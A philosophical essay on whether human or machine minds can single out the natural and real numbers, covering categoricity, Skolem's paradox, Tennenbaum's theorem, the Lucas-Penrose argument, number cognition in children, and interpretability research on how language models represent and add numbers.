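By the induction axiom, if 0 has a property, and the successor of any number with the property also has it, then every number has it. Being on the chain that starts from 0 is such a property, so every number is on that chain. Yudkowsky holds that axioms like this pin down which objects we are talking about, rather than stating assumptions about objects we already have in mind. If he is right, a description can be enough to single out a structure, and nobody needs to grasp the numbers more directly.

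First-order arithmetic replaces this axiom with an infinite list of axioms, one for each formula. Yudkowsky's sequel, *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* (2012), explains that the list excludes closed loops of numbers but not the extra chains. It gives the example of a computer program that never stops. In some unintended models, the program may stop after a number of steps that lies on an extra chain. If so, the first-order axioms don't imply that it runs for ever.

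### The objection that this presupposes sets

The economist Steven Landsburg replied to Yudkowsky in *Accounting for Numbers* (2012), on his blog The Big Questions. He had already called the second-order approach "entirely unsatisfactory" in another post there, *That Does Not Compute* (2012). His main objection is that the uniqueness theorem belongs to set theory, so Yudkowsky's explanation of how we grasp numbers assumes we already grasp sets, even though people studied numbers for thousands of years before anyone studied sets formally. Landsburg also thinks the imaginary logician is impossible, because anyone who understands what a proof is understands what a sequence of steps is, and so already knows a good deal about whole numbers.

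Landsburg adds that second-order logic isn't really logic, because no computer can check its proofs. This is too strong, because a computer can check proofs that use certain rules for second-order logic, and everything those rules let us derive does follow. But no such set of rules yields everything that follows. The second-order axioms of arithmetic have essentially one model, so every truth about the whole numbers follows from them, and Gödel showed that no mechanical procedure can list all of those truths and no falsehoods. Rules for deriving sentences from the axioms therefore aren't enough to explain what the axioms imply. We also have to understand what "every property" means, which is Landsburg's main point.

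His objection is even more serious for the real numbers. To understand completeness at face value, a thinker has to understand "every collection of real numbers", and there are more of those collections than there are real numbers. Landsburg himself thinks that numbers are out there and that our intuition has direct access to them. A reader, Keshav Srinivasan, asked whether this access gives us any facts about numbers that thought alone couldn't. The post gives no example of such a fact, and without one it is hard to tell direct access from confidence in the axioms.

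Leon Henkin showed in 1950 how much depends on the meaning of "every collection". On his reading of second-order logic, the phrase covers the collections in some stock, which must include every collection the language can define but need not include all collections. The algebraic numbers still don't fit the axioms, because the language can define the whole numbers and use them to define a series that adds up to π. But second-order logic now behaves like first-order logic with two kinds of object, so the theorems about first-order logic apply again. One model of the axioms is countable, so it leaves out most real numbers, though it includes π. Its stock leaves out the collections that would reveal the gaps. Another model contains infinitesimals, but its stock has no collection of exactly the infinitesimals.

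The two readings have the same axioms and rules of proof. A thinker can't rule out Henkin's reading by insisting that "every collection" means every collection, because on that reading her statement would also be about the limited stock of collections.

Even on the face-value reading, we can prove that there is exactly one complete ordered field and still not know something quite basic about it. Cantor's continuum hypothesis is that every infinite collection of real numbers is either countable or as large as the collection of all real numbers. Because the second-order axioms leave only one structure, they must imply either this hypothesis or its negation. But Baldwin and Brîncuş (2026) point out in *Carnapian Frameworks and Categoricity of Arithmetic via Inferential ω-logics* that which of the two they imply depends on the background set theory. The standard axioms of set theory don't settle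 the hypothesis.

### Putnam's argument

In *Models and Reality* (1980), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam turned Skolem's paradox into a general argument about reference. Suppose we write down everything we believe, or would believe at the end of inquiry, and add every measurement anyone will ever make. If this is consistent, it has unintended models, and the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem lets us find a countable one that agrees with all the measurements. So our theory and evidence together don't determine which model we mean. Putnam argues that we can't exclude the unintended models by adding a condition, for example that "set" must refer to real sets, or that our words must stand in the right causal relation to their objects. He replies that any such condition is just more theory, and we can reinterpret its words along with all the others.

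The philosopher David Lewis and others have objected that this confuses a condition with a statement of it. If causal contact is part of what makes "tomato" refer to tomatoes, then an interpretation on which it refers to something else is wrong because that contact is missing, even if someone could also reinterpret the words "causal contact". This seems right, and it works for tomatoes. But it only helps if there is a suitable condition, and the real numbers aren't in causal contact with anyone. Lewis suggested that some things are more natural objects of reference than others. Perhaps the full collection of real numbers is more natural than a countable part of it, but it is hard to see how we could check this.

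Another objection is that Putnam can state his argument only if it is mistaken. To explain that a countable model leaves out real numbers, he has to talk about the real numbers it leaves out. Putnam could answer that he is only drawing out the consequences of his opponents' assumptions. He thought that we understand mathematical language by knowing how to use it, and that it is a mistake to think someone must still connect it to one of many models. So he did not conclude that nobody can talk about the real numbers.

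Tim Button and Sean Walsh develop a similar challenge in *Philosophy and Model Theory* (2018). As Baldwin and Brîncuş summarise it, someone who denies that people have a special faculty of mathematical intuition can't refer to a structure by acquaintance, so she must use a description. First-order descriptions are too weak, and to explain any stronger logic she has to use mathematical concepts of the kind she was trying to secure.

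Baldwin and Brîncuş reply that mathematicians pick out a structure by constructing it in ordinary set theory, for example by using Dedekind's cuts to construct the real numbers. Anything with the same form as the construction then counts as the same structure. They call this acquaintance by definition or construction, which is almost the opposite of what Russell meant by "acquaintance". They agree with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap that the question of whether mathematicians have really picked out the structure, apart from any framework such as set theory, has no content. This is a fair account of how mathematicians work. But Skolem's paradox concerns set theory itself, and if we may not ask which sets a mathematician's words are about, it's hard to see what makes the full collection of real numbers the correct interpretation rather than a countable one.

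### Whether computing could settle the matter

People's ability to add and multiply might single out the whole numbers, even though the axioms don't. In 1959, Stanley Tennenbaum proved that Peano arithmetic has only one countable computable model, the standard one. Hermes and Kirst explain that a model is computable if we can use ordinary whole numbers as codes for its members and a program can work out sums and products from the codes. Other countable models have extra chains, and no program can do their arithmetic.

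Volker Halbach and Leon Horsten argued in *Computational Structuralism* (2005) that our ability to add and multiply explains how we single out the standard numbers. On their account, we mean a structure in which we can compute, and Tennenbaum's theorem shows that there is only one.

Button and Peter Smith rejected this argument in *The Philosophical Significance of Tennenbaum's Theorem* (2012). A function is computable if some procedure always gives its value after a finite number of steps, and "finite" means that one could count the steps with an ordinary whole number. So someone who doubts that we have singled out those numbers will also doubt that we have singled out the computable functions. If we could take "finite" for granted, we wouldn't need Tennenbaum's theorem, because we could just say that every whole number has only finitely many numbers below it. A defender who says she is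 relying on the practice of computing, not on a theory of it, still faces the sceptic about plus and quus, who needs only the fact that people have worked out finitely many sums.

The theorem also depends on which operations we treat as basic. Pakhomov (2022), in *How to Escape Tennenbaum's Theorem*, constructs a theory that has a computable unintended model but is equivalent to Peano arithmetic, in the sense that each can define the other's terms. In place of addition and multiplication, it has a single, rather contrived relation between three objects. Pakhomov also proves that this can't work for any theory equivalent to the full list of arithmetical truths. And Halbach and Horsten could reply that people compute sums and products, not Pakhomov's relation.

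None of this applies to the real numbers. There are too many of them to code with whole numbers, so they aren't a computable structure in Tennenbaum's sense. The real algebraic numbers are computable, because we can code each one as a polynomial and the position of one of its roots, and programs can then add, multiply and compare them exactly. The square root of two, for example, is the second root of x² − 2. There is also a computable structure with infinitesimals that satisfies the same first-order sentences as the real numbers. If "the real numbers" had to mean a structure in which we can compute this way, we would mean something other than the real numbers.

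We could relax the requirement and let a program stand for a number if it can produce as many decimal places as we ask for. This includes π, but there are only countably many programs, so it still leaves out most real numbers.

### Agreement between speakers, and rules with infinitely many premises

Charles Parsons, and more recently Button and Walsh, have defended another repair, called internal categoricity. We can prove within second-order logic, using only rules that a computer can check, that any two complete ordered fields have the same structure. The proof doesn't require us to step outside our language and compare its models.

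Suppose Ana and Ben each have their own words for the real numbers. Ana accepts completeness for any collection of her numbers that she comes to understand, including collections Ben describes to her. If Ben's numbers included π and hers did not, he could describe the collection of her numbers that are smaller than some fraction below π. This collection has 4 as an upper bound, so Ana has to accept that it has a least upper bound, which would be π. They can continue in this way and prove that their numbers match completely. The proof would be the same if Ben were a machine that used its words in the same open-ended way.

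This is the most useful of the repairs, since it explains why people who accept the second-order axioms never discover that they mean different structures. It also works on Henkin's reading, because Ana and Ben share the same stock of collections. But for the same reason, it doesn't determine which structure they share. A sceptic can reinterpret both their vocabularies at once, so that they agree perfectly about a countable model.

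We can also strengthen the rules of inference. The older version, the ω-rule, lets us infer that every number has a property once we have shown that 0 has it, 1 has it, 2 has it and so on for ever. (ω is a symbol for the sequence of whole numbers.) With this rule we can derive every truth of arithmetic, but the axioms still have unintended models. Baldwin and Brîncuş strengthen the rule in another paper, *Categoricity for an inferential ω-logic and in L_{ω1,ω}* (2026), by letting the property mention any object in the model, including an extra one. Suppose a model has an extra number d. Then 0 is not d, 1 is not d, 2 is not d and so on, so by the new rule no number is d. But d is a number, so d is not d, a contradiction. There can therefore be no extra numbers, and even a very weak first-order theory of arithmetic becomes categorical.

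No one could finish applying a rule with infinitely many premises. Baldwin and Brîncuş agree with the logician Alonzo Church that people can't systematically follow such a rule in practice, though it may have a place in theory. They also argue that their approach isn't circular, because it presupposes only the ideas of a finite and a countable collection, and nothing about numbers or their order. But they call a collection finite if no one-to-one pairing matches it with only a part of itself. The sceptic will ask whether "no pairing" covers all the pairings there are, just as she asked about "every collection".

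The new rule doesn't help with the real numbers anyway, because it requires a name for every member of the intended structure, and a countable vocabulary can't supply one for every real number. If we instead named every real algebraic number, which a countable vocabulary allows, and added the new rule to the first-order axioms for the real numbers, the axioms would become categorical, but they would single out the real algebraic numbers.

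### Whether most real numbers are indescribable

People often argue that nearly all real numbers must be indescribable. A description is a finite string of symbols, so there are only countably many descriptions, but there are uncountably many real numbers.

Joel David Hamkins, David Linetsky and Jonas Reitz showed in *Pointwise Definable Models of Set Theory* (2013) that this argument is mistaken. It assumes there is a list matching each description with the number it describes, so that Cantor's method can produce a number not on the list. Set theory does provide such a list when the vocabulary is limited. If we can use only addition, multiplication and order, for example, we can describe exactly the real algebraic numbers, which don't include π. But if we can use the whole language of set theory, making the list requires defining when a description in that language is true of a number. Tarski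 proved that no sufficiently rich language can define truth for its own sentences, so we can't assume that set theory provides the list.

Hamkins and his colleagues also proved that if set theory is consistent, it has models in which every object, including every real number, has a description that fits nothing else. The real numbers are still uncountable in these models. As with Skolem's paradox, we could number them from outside the model by listing their descriptions, but the model doesn't contain that list.

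This shows only that counting can't rule out the possibility that every real number has a description. Whether each number has a description is also a separate question from whether a description fits the structure as a whole. Each real algebraic number can be described using addition, multiplication and order, yet no first-order sentence in those terms distinguishes the real algebraic numbers from the real numbers. "The complete ordered field", taken at face value, fits only one structure, and someone can understand that description while being able to describe only a few of the numbers in the structure.

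## Whether people hold the real numbers in a better way than machines

A person has about 86 billion nerve cells in her brain and encounters only finitely many sentences, sums and diagrams in her life. If she still means the real numbers, rather than a countable structure that satisfies the same first-order sentences, something about her brain, history or surroundings must explain how. According to the parity view, a machine could also have whatever explains it.

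The best argument for parity is that each candidate explanation of how people mean the real numbers could also apply to a machine, so a defender of parity doesn't have to know which explanation is right. If an inner mechanism lets people mean the real numbers, a machine could contain a mechanism organised in the same way. If people borrow the reference of "real number" from mathematicians, a machine that defers to mathematicians in the same way could borrow it too. If people accept the completeness axiom for any collection they ever come to understand, a machine could use the axiom in the same open-ended way. And if the full collection of real numbers is simply the most natural thing for the words to refer to, it is as natural for a machine's words as for a person's.

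If none of them is right, people have only descriptions that fit more than one structure, or hypotheses about what other people mean. The complaint that a machine has "only a description" of the real numbers then fails, because it applies equally to the person making it. She could still argue that the machine's description is worse than hers, or that the machine can't use it, but she would have to show this by testing particular machines.

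One objection to parity is that people have conscious experience, which machines may lack. But even on Bourget's theory, people grasp the real numbers only partially, and partly through a description that they consciously understand, so experience gives them less of an advantage here than it does with red. The argument for parity also assumes that a program could do everything a brain does. That assumption needs support, because a brain can be finite and still work in a way that no program can reproduce. Even if parity holds, it means only that machines could grasp the real numbers as well as people do, not that any existing system does.

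### Why Peano arithmetic seems to be about the whole numbers

Gödel proved that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. We can then add an axiom that it is *inconsistent* without causing a contradiction. The new axiom means that some whole number codes a proof that 0 = 1. Both theories have models, but mathematicians take Peano arithmetic to be about the whole numbers and the enlarged theory to be wrong about them. In any model of the enlarged theory, the number that codes the supposed proof lies on an extra chain. No calculation could refute the new axiom, because it sets no limit on the proof's length.

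Why, then, do people trust the first theory and not the second? A participant asked this in an online debate about how to make a computer understand the whole numbers as people seem to. He thought this must be possible, since people aren't magical, but he couldn't see how. Second-order logic didn't seem to help him, because any system whose proofs a computer can check leaves some truths about the whole numbers unproved. Set theory proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but then we have to ask why we trust set theory, and nobody is born believing its axioms.

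One answer was that people form mathematical beliefs like other beliefs, by learning from experience, and only later learn to rely on proof. A computer could do the same. The questioner replied that this left out the mysterious part, how a program would get from statistics to the axioms. He suspected that a program that could do this wouldn't stop at Peano's axioms and would find other interesting ones. He was right to ask for details, but the answer supports parity between people and machines without them, because it doesn't appeal to anything that only people have. Its weakness is that the experience it relies on also fits the enlarged theory. Mathematicians have used Peano arithmetic for over a century without finding a contradiction, but on the enlarged theory the contradiction might lie further out than anyone will ever look.

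A better answer is that a learner that prefers simple hypotheses will prefer the ordinary whole numbers. These are what we get by starting from 0 and repeatedly taking the next number, and nothing else. Extra chains of numbers would take more information to specify. The participant who suggested this thought that a similar definition gives the real numbers. It uses the largest collection whose members we can keep taking apart by a rule, rather than the smallest collection we can build up by a rule. Unending strings of digits are like this, because removing the first digit always leaves another unending string.

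This explains why people and machines would both favour the intended structures, but not how they have those structures in mind at all, because "nothing else" and "the largest collection" are open to the same doubt as "every collection" in the completeness axiom.

Nutting (2013), in *Understanding Arithmetic through Definitions*, argues that people must already have some grip on the structure of arithmetic before definitions can teach them anything. Leibniz defined 2 as 1 + 1, 3 as 2 + 1 and 4 as 3 + 1, and proved that 2 + 2 = 4 like this:

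2 + 2 = 2 + (1 + 1) = (2 + 1) + 1 = 3 + 1 = 4

Nutting thinks that people can understand the proof only if they already understand how the numbers are structured. If she is right, people have more than definitions. But she holds that a satisfying theory must explain where this prior understanding comes from without relying on a faculty whose workings nobody can describe. If people learn it or have a suitable inner mechanism for it, a machine could have it too.

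### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The British philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that people can prove things no machine can. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose a machine M proves exactly the statements of arithmetic that Lucas can prove. From M's design, we can construct a statement G to the effect that M never proves G. If M proved G, it could also check that it had and prove that G is false, so it would be inconsistent. So if M is consistent, it never proves G, and G is true. Lucas can follow this reasoning to see that G is true, so he can prove something that M can't. Since M could have been any machine, he concludes that he isn't a machine.

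The standard reply, which Putnam gave in 1960, is that this reasoning proves only that *if* M is consistent, then G is true. M can prove that too. To assert G itself, Lucas would have to know that M is consistent, and there is no general method for finding this out. He can't rely on his own consistency either, because people don't know that they are consistent. Even Frege accepted a principle that led to a contradiction. Lucas answered that people drop contradictions when they find them. But a machine could do this too, and dropping the contradictions found so far doesn't show that none remain.

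Penrose tried to avoid the problem by starting from the mathematicians. He argued that they know their methods prove only truths, so if they learned that their methods were those of M, they would know that M was consistent. Chalmers objected in 1995 that this assumption leads to a contradiction whether or not the mathematicians are machines. Someone who is certain that everything she can prove is true can construct a statement like G about her own reasoning, prove it, and so contradict herself. Penrose's contradiction therefore gives us no reason to reject the idea that people are machines, because we can reject his assumption instead.

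The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made a simpler reply in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts it. That doesn't make him a worse thinker than the rest of us, and M's inability to prove G may not make M a worse thinker either. The argument still supports a weaker claim, which Benacerraf defended in 1967, that if people are machines, they may be unable to find out which machines they are.

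The argument would also give little reason to think that people hold the real numbers in a better way than machines. Gödel's theorem applies only to theories that can express enough about the whole numbers. The first-order theory of the real numbers with addition, multiplication and order can't do this, because no formula in its vocabulary defines the whole numbers. Tarski's method decides every sentence of that theory, so a machine can prove any truth in it that a person could see.

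### Solomonoff induction and uncomputable worlds

The other claim of human advantage concerns the hypotheses available to a machine. In the 1960s, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method of prediction, now called Solomonoff induction. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from and gives shorter programs more weight. An n-bit program starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. The method discards programs whose output doesn't match the data, then predicts what comes next by combining the remaining programs' predictions in proportion to their weights.

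Suppose that the data so far are 010101 and that only two programs fit. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 for ever. The other is 13 bits long and prints 010101 followed by an endless row of 1s. Their weights are 1/1024 and 1/8192, so the first counts for eight times as much as the second. The probability that the next digit is 0 is therefore

(1/1024) / (1/1024 + 1/8192) = 8/9

If the next digit turns out to be 1, the method drops the first program. In reality, infinitely many programs fit any data, and no computer can calculate all their predictions, because it can't always determine whether a program will ever print another digit. The weights also depend on the programming language, which someone has to choose in advance.

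Wei Dai, a computer engineer, described a puzzle about this method in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012). Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose aliens give us a box and claim it can do this. We would doubt the claim without ruling it out, but Solomonoff induction rules it out because no program gives all the answers such a box would give.

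We could try to fix this by allowing every hypothesis we can state in some powerful logic, even if no program could compute its predictions. Dai answers that the aliens could then offer a box that decides the truth of every statement in that logic. By Tarski's theorem, the logic can't define its own truths, so it has no finite description of the box, and the new method gives the aliens' claim a probability of zero. One critic objected that the box is impossible, because we could ask it about its own answers and produce a contradiction. Dai replied that the box decides only statements of the logic, not statements about the universe that contains the box.

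Dai's second argument is based on Berry's paradox. For any rule that assigns probabilities to the whole numbers, we can describe a number as the smallest one to which the rule gives less than some tiny probability. That description is short, so a rule that favours short descriptions should give the number a reasonable probability, but by definition it doesn't. A commenter objected that Solomonoff induction wouldn't count the phrase as a description, because a program can't use it to find the number. Dai thinks we should still allow for the possibility that the laws of physics allow a device that finds it.

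The best reply is that Solomonoff induction will still predict as well as any computable rival, whatever the world is like. Let D(x) be the probability that some computable method of prediction gives to a string of data x, and let M(x) be the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to it. Then

M(x) ≥ 2⁻ᵏ D(x)

where k depends on the rival method but not on the data. If k is 100, say, Solomonoff induction may do worse than the rival by a total of up to 100 bits, where each bit means that it gave the data half the probability. Over a million observations, that is an average of at most 0.0001 bits each. If a person's ways of making predictions are computable, she is one of these rivals, even if she believes in the aliens' box.

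Her belief also doesn't let her make better use of the box. She might ask it whether a program will stop and bet on the answer, but some of the programs in Solomonoff's mixture also use the box's answers to predict other things. If these predictions keep succeeding, those programs gain weight relative to the others.

Still, she seems to believe something that no program in the mixture expresses, which is that the box would be right about every program, including those nobody will ever ask about. When the box correctly says that a program will never stop, no observation will ever fully confirm it. So "the box is always right" and "the box is right whenever anyone can check" lead to the same predictions, although they seem to mean different things. The reply shows that people don't predict better, but it doesn't explain how anyone can mean the stronger claim. The same problem arises with the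 real numbers, because no measurement can distinguish a number from all the fractions close to it.

Even so, the puzzle is about an ideal method with a fixed list of hypotheses, and it doesn't show that people can think something that machines can't. When Dai describes a box that goes beyond one logic, he uses a richer language, and a machine could do the same. If a machine's design limited it to one language, we would have to ask whether the human brain also has a limit that its owner couldn't describe.

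### The number sense

People might still have an advantage if they were born with some representation of the real numbers. Human infants and many animals have a number sense, or approximate number system, which lets them estimate how many things there are without counting. Its main characteristic, according to Clarke and Beck's *The Number Sense Represents (Rational) Numbers*, is that accuracy depends on the ratio between two numbers, not on the difference, so telling 8 from 10 is easier than telling 10 from 12. Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke showed six-month-old infants pictures of 8 dots until they grew bored, and found that the infants became interested again when shown 16 dots or 4, but not 12.

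Randy Gallistel and Rochel Gelman proposed in 2000 that this system represents real numbers. They argued that duration is continuous, so the brain must represent it with something continuous. Experiments with rats suggested that the brain uses the same kind of quantity for number, so they concluded that it represents numbers as continuous too. In a later paper with colleagues, they suggested that the real numbers come first psychologically, and that people then picked out the whole numbers through language. If this were right, people would need a definition of the real numbers only to talk about them.

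Clarke and Beck think the argument fails because a representation needn't resemble what it represents. The symbol "√2" is not continuous, but it stands for an irrational number, and computers use continuous voltages to stand for 0 and 1. Clarke and Beck also know of no behaviour suggesting that the system represents √2, and think it represents whole numbers and fractions. In one study, six-month-olds who had grown used to seeing four blue pellets for every yellow shape looked longer when the ratio changed to two to one, although the total number of objects had varied throughout.

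In a study of infants aged 10 to 12 months, each infant saw two jars of lollipops, and the experimenter took one lollipop from each without showing its colour. One jar held 16 pink lollipops and 4 black ones, and the other held 24 pink and 96 black. Infants who liked pink went for the lollipop from the first jar, where 80% were pink, although the second jar contained more pink ones. The infants could have compared areas of colour instead of numbers, but the study with pellets controlled for this.

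Researchers still disagree about whether the human number sense represents real numbers. Dramkin and Odic (2021) think that behaviour is a poor test of this and that we should trust the mathematical models of the number sense, which treat its representations as real numbers. But scientists often use continuous models for convenience. A smooth curve can describe population growth well, even though populations come in whole numbers. Gross, Kowalsky and Burge (2021) argue that the system represents "pure magnitudes", an ancient Greek idea of quantity that leaves open whether the quantity is continuous. *Part–whole effects in visual number estimation*, a study of how people judge displays of objects cut in half, offers some support for the view that the system represents fractions, since its results fit the idea that people sometimes treat nine halves as four and a half objects. In *The approximate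 number system represents magnitude and precision*, Gallistel (2021) now holds that brains represent the rational numbers, in a format similar to the one computers use.

Even if Gallistel and Gelman had been right in 2000, the number sense wouldn't have given people the concept of the real numbers. Continuity isn't enough, since the column in a mercury thermometer is also continuous and a thermometer doesn't have the concept. The number sense has trouble telling 10 dots from 11, so it can't tell √2 from a nearby fraction, and nothing in it corresponds to the completeness axiom.

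### How children learn to count

Children learn exact numbers in a different way. An English-speaking child of about two and a half can often recite several number words in order. If an experimenter asks her for one toy fish, she hands over one, but if he asks for any other number, she hands over several. Over the next year or more, she learns what "two" means, then "three" and sometimes "four". She then realises that she can count out any number she can recite.

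The psychologist Susan Carey argues in *Cognitive Foundations of Arithmetic* that children construct the system of whole numbers from other mental resources instead of being born with it. As *Absence perception and the philosophy of zero* summarises her account, children first memorise the number words as a meaningless list, like "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". They then connect the first few words with small groups whose size they can see at a glance, notice that the next word goes with one more object, and infer that this holds for the rest of the list.

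Le Corre and Carey (2008), in *Why the verbal counting principles are constructed out of representations of small sets of individuals*, explain that counting correctly means always using the words in the same order, giving each object exactly one word, and taking the last word as the number of objects. Together these principles guarantee that each word stands for one more than the word before it. Le Corre and Carey tested whether children learn the larger number words by connecting them with the number sense. They showed children groups of dots too briefly to count and asked how many there were. Some children who could count correctly to ten couldn't give sensible estimates for more than four dots, so they seem to have learned to count without making that connection.

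In 2006, Lance Rips and colleagues objected that Carey's account assumes what it is supposed to explain. A child who knows that "two" means one more than "one", and "three" one more than "two", has evidence that fits both the whole numbers and a system that loops, like the hours on a clock. To draw the right conclusion, she must already think of the numbers as a sequence that never loops back. Defenders of Carey reply that this is just the ordinary problem of induction, since any finite evidence fits many rules and learners still tend to settle on the natural one. That seems a fair answer to how children come to prefer one rule to another, but it is less convincing as an answer to how they can think of an endless sequence at all.

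Rips and his colleagues think that children need to grasp general principles close to Peano's axioms, for instance that every number has a successor and that no two numbers have the same one. If they are right, children learn the whole numbers through something like a description. Carey thinks children learn them through a hypothesis that goes beyond their evidence. Baldwin and Brîncuş draw on Carey's work to argue that children become "acquainted" with the number sequence as they learn it. But this kind of acquaintance comes from learning from examples, which a machine can also do.

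Children also seem to learn only gradually that numbers never end. David Barner and colleagues found that children don't apply the rule "one more object, next number" to all numbers until years after they learn to count. For *Everything is Infinite* (2023), Sullivan, Cramer-Benjamin and colleagues interviewed 112 American children aged four to seven about number, space and time. Most believed that all three were infinite in some sense, but they were more likely to say that one can always add another unit than that there is no end. According to *Symbolic representations of infinity*, many adults, including some schoolteachers, have only a rudimentary understanding of infinity, and adults in one study didn't rank endlessness among the key properties of a number system.

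### From fractions to real numbers

Counting gives children the whole numbers but nothing between them. In *Never Getting to Zero* (2005), Carol Smith, Gregg Solomon and Carey interviewed American children in grades three to six, roughly eight to twelve years old. They asked whether there are any numbers between 0 and 1 and whether someone who kept halving a number would ever get to zero, and they asked similar questions about cutting up matter. Children who mentioned numbers between 0 and 1 without prompting were much more likely to say that the halving could go on forever. They were also better at comparing fractions and decimals, and tended to think that matter could be divided without end.

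Because these abilities tended to appear together, Smith and her colleagues concluded that children change their concept of number, from something one counts with to something one can also divide, rather than just adding facts about fractions to what they already know. They also concluded that learning about number helps children understand matter, and vice versa. The researchers didn't follow the same children over time, so they can't tell which change came first. But the pattern is hard to explain if children have the numbers between 0 and 1 directly in mind from the start.

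A child who understands endless division still hasn't reached the real numbers, because halving a fraction always gives another fraction, and so what she has learned is also true of the fractions alone. *Origins of numbers* suggests that people reached the real numbers by trying to make arithmetic and geometry fit together, a process that began when the Greeks discovered that the diagonal of a square can't be expressed as a fraction of its side. Baldwin and Brîncuş point out that Euclid's line contained only some irrational points, those he could describe by particular constructions, whereas Dedekind's contains a point for every cut. Mathematicians therefore worked with lines for more than two thousand years before anyone had an exact concept of all the real numbers. Most people who have that concept today learned it from a definition.

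## What language models hold inside when they handle numbers

Researchers can record every activation in an openly available language model, change some of them, and see how its answers change, an advantage they would not have in studying mathematicians. Most of what they have learned this way about how models handle numbers concerns small whole numbers and simple sums.

### Reading and altering activations

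The simplest way to read an activation is with a probe. Researchers collect the activations that a model computes for many numbers at one layer. They then look for a list of coefficients w and a constant c such that, for each activation h, the quantity

w · h + c

comes close to some property of the number, such as its size. (To get w · h, we multiply each entry of h by the matching entry of w and add up the results.) Finally, they test the probe on examples they didn't use to fit it.

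In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven small models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. The models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation, but with mixed notation they got only 50% to 70% right, where guessing would score 50%. Yet a probe applied to the activation at the end of the question identified the larger number at least 93% of the time in every model. Mistral-7B almost always named whichever number came second, but a probe got the right answer from its activations 96% of the time.

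As Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge, a probe can detect information in a model without showing that the model uses it. The probe results therefore don't establish that these models knew the answer and couldn't say it.

To find out whether a model uses part of an activation, researchers have to change that part. They can replace it with the corresponding part from another run (patching), delete it (ablation), or push it in a chosen direction (steering). Suppose a model is working on 37 + 45, and researchers replace its activation for 37 with its activation for 52 from a run on 52 + 45. If the model now answers 97, the activation contains something that distinguishes 52 from 37, and the model uses it. A large change can push a network into a state it would never reach by itself, so careful experiments include comparisons, such as similar random changes.

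### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models with six to eight billion weights on all 10,000 problems a + b in which a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98%.

They began with how GPT-J's activations change from one number to the next. One component rose almost in a straight line from 0 to 99. Others went up and down at regular intervals, most clearly every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100, partly because it was also strong and partly because our number system is based on ten. They proposed that the activation for a number a is approximately

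h(a) = C B(a)

where B(a) is a list of nine numbers:

a,
cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2),
cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5),
cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10),
cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)

C is a table of coefficients, fitted to the model, that turns these nine numbers into a full activation. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle. The numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a position on the circle with period 10, while the circle with period 2 only separates even numbers from odd ones. The first entry, a, grows steadily and stretches the circles into coils, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the arrangement a generalised helix.

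A close fit would show only that the helix describes the activations, so they also tested whether the model uses it. They ran GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first number, replaced the activation for that number with the one the formula gives for the right number, and measured how much the model's score for the right answer rose. At the best layer, the real activation for the right number raised the score by 8.34 on average, and the formula's version raised it by 7.21. Nine components that a standard statistical method chose to capture as much of the variation as possible raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09.

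The formula also worked for numbers that Kantamneni and Tegmark had left out of the fit. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, so that the helix put them in the wrong order, inserting its values no longer helped. Deleting just the helix from the activations did about as much damage as deleting the activations entirely. This is good evidence that GPT-J uses the helix to add.

But the helix is only part of what GPT-J holds about numbers. The statistical components did better than the helix on three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. The activations also had a sharp break at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently.

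### Adding by rotation

If each number has an angle, a model can add two numbers by adding their angles. Take 37 + 45. On the circle with period 10, each step from one number to the next is 36°. The angle for 37 is 37 × 36° = 1332°, which is the same as 252° after three full turns, and the angle for 45 is the same as 180°. Then

252° + 180° = 432°, which is the same as 72°

and 72° is two steps, so the last digit is 2. On the circle with period 100, each step is 3.6°, so

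133.2° + 162° = 295.2°

which is 82 steps.

The first circle is still useful because neighbouring numbers on the second are so close together that a small error could turn 82 into 81 or 83. On the first circle they are ten times as far apart, so a model can get the rough size from the second circle and the exact last digit from the first. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use circles because of this tolerance for error. When they added numbers along the straight line that best fitted GPT-J's activations, they got less than 20% of the sums below 100 right, although the line fitted very closely. GPT-J itself got over 80% right.

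They also traced the steps through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the helices for a and b to the last position in the text. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into scores for the possible answers. How the model builds the new helix is less clear. It could use the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

but Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate this calculation. The helix for the answer also fitted Llama less well, so Llama may use other methods too.

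GPT-J's mistakes fit this account. More than 70% of its wrong numerical answers were exactly 10 too high or 10 too low. These errors weren't significantly more common in sums that required carrying, so they don't seem to come from forgetting to carry, as such mistakes often do in children. Numbers ten apart share their positions on three of the four circles, so the model can easily confuse them when it turns the helix into an answer. Queloz and Beckmann count systematic errors among the signs of understanding, and GPT-J's errors come from the way it adds rather than from gaps in what it has memorised.

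### Structures that a model holds but doesn't use

Language models also arrange the months in a circle, with December next to January. But Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B works out which month is six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 into February, rather than by moving six places round the circle. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from questions about months into ordinary addition problems, the model gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never answered with a month. Even when the model had got a question about months wrong, the copied activation produced the right sum in 63% of trials, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

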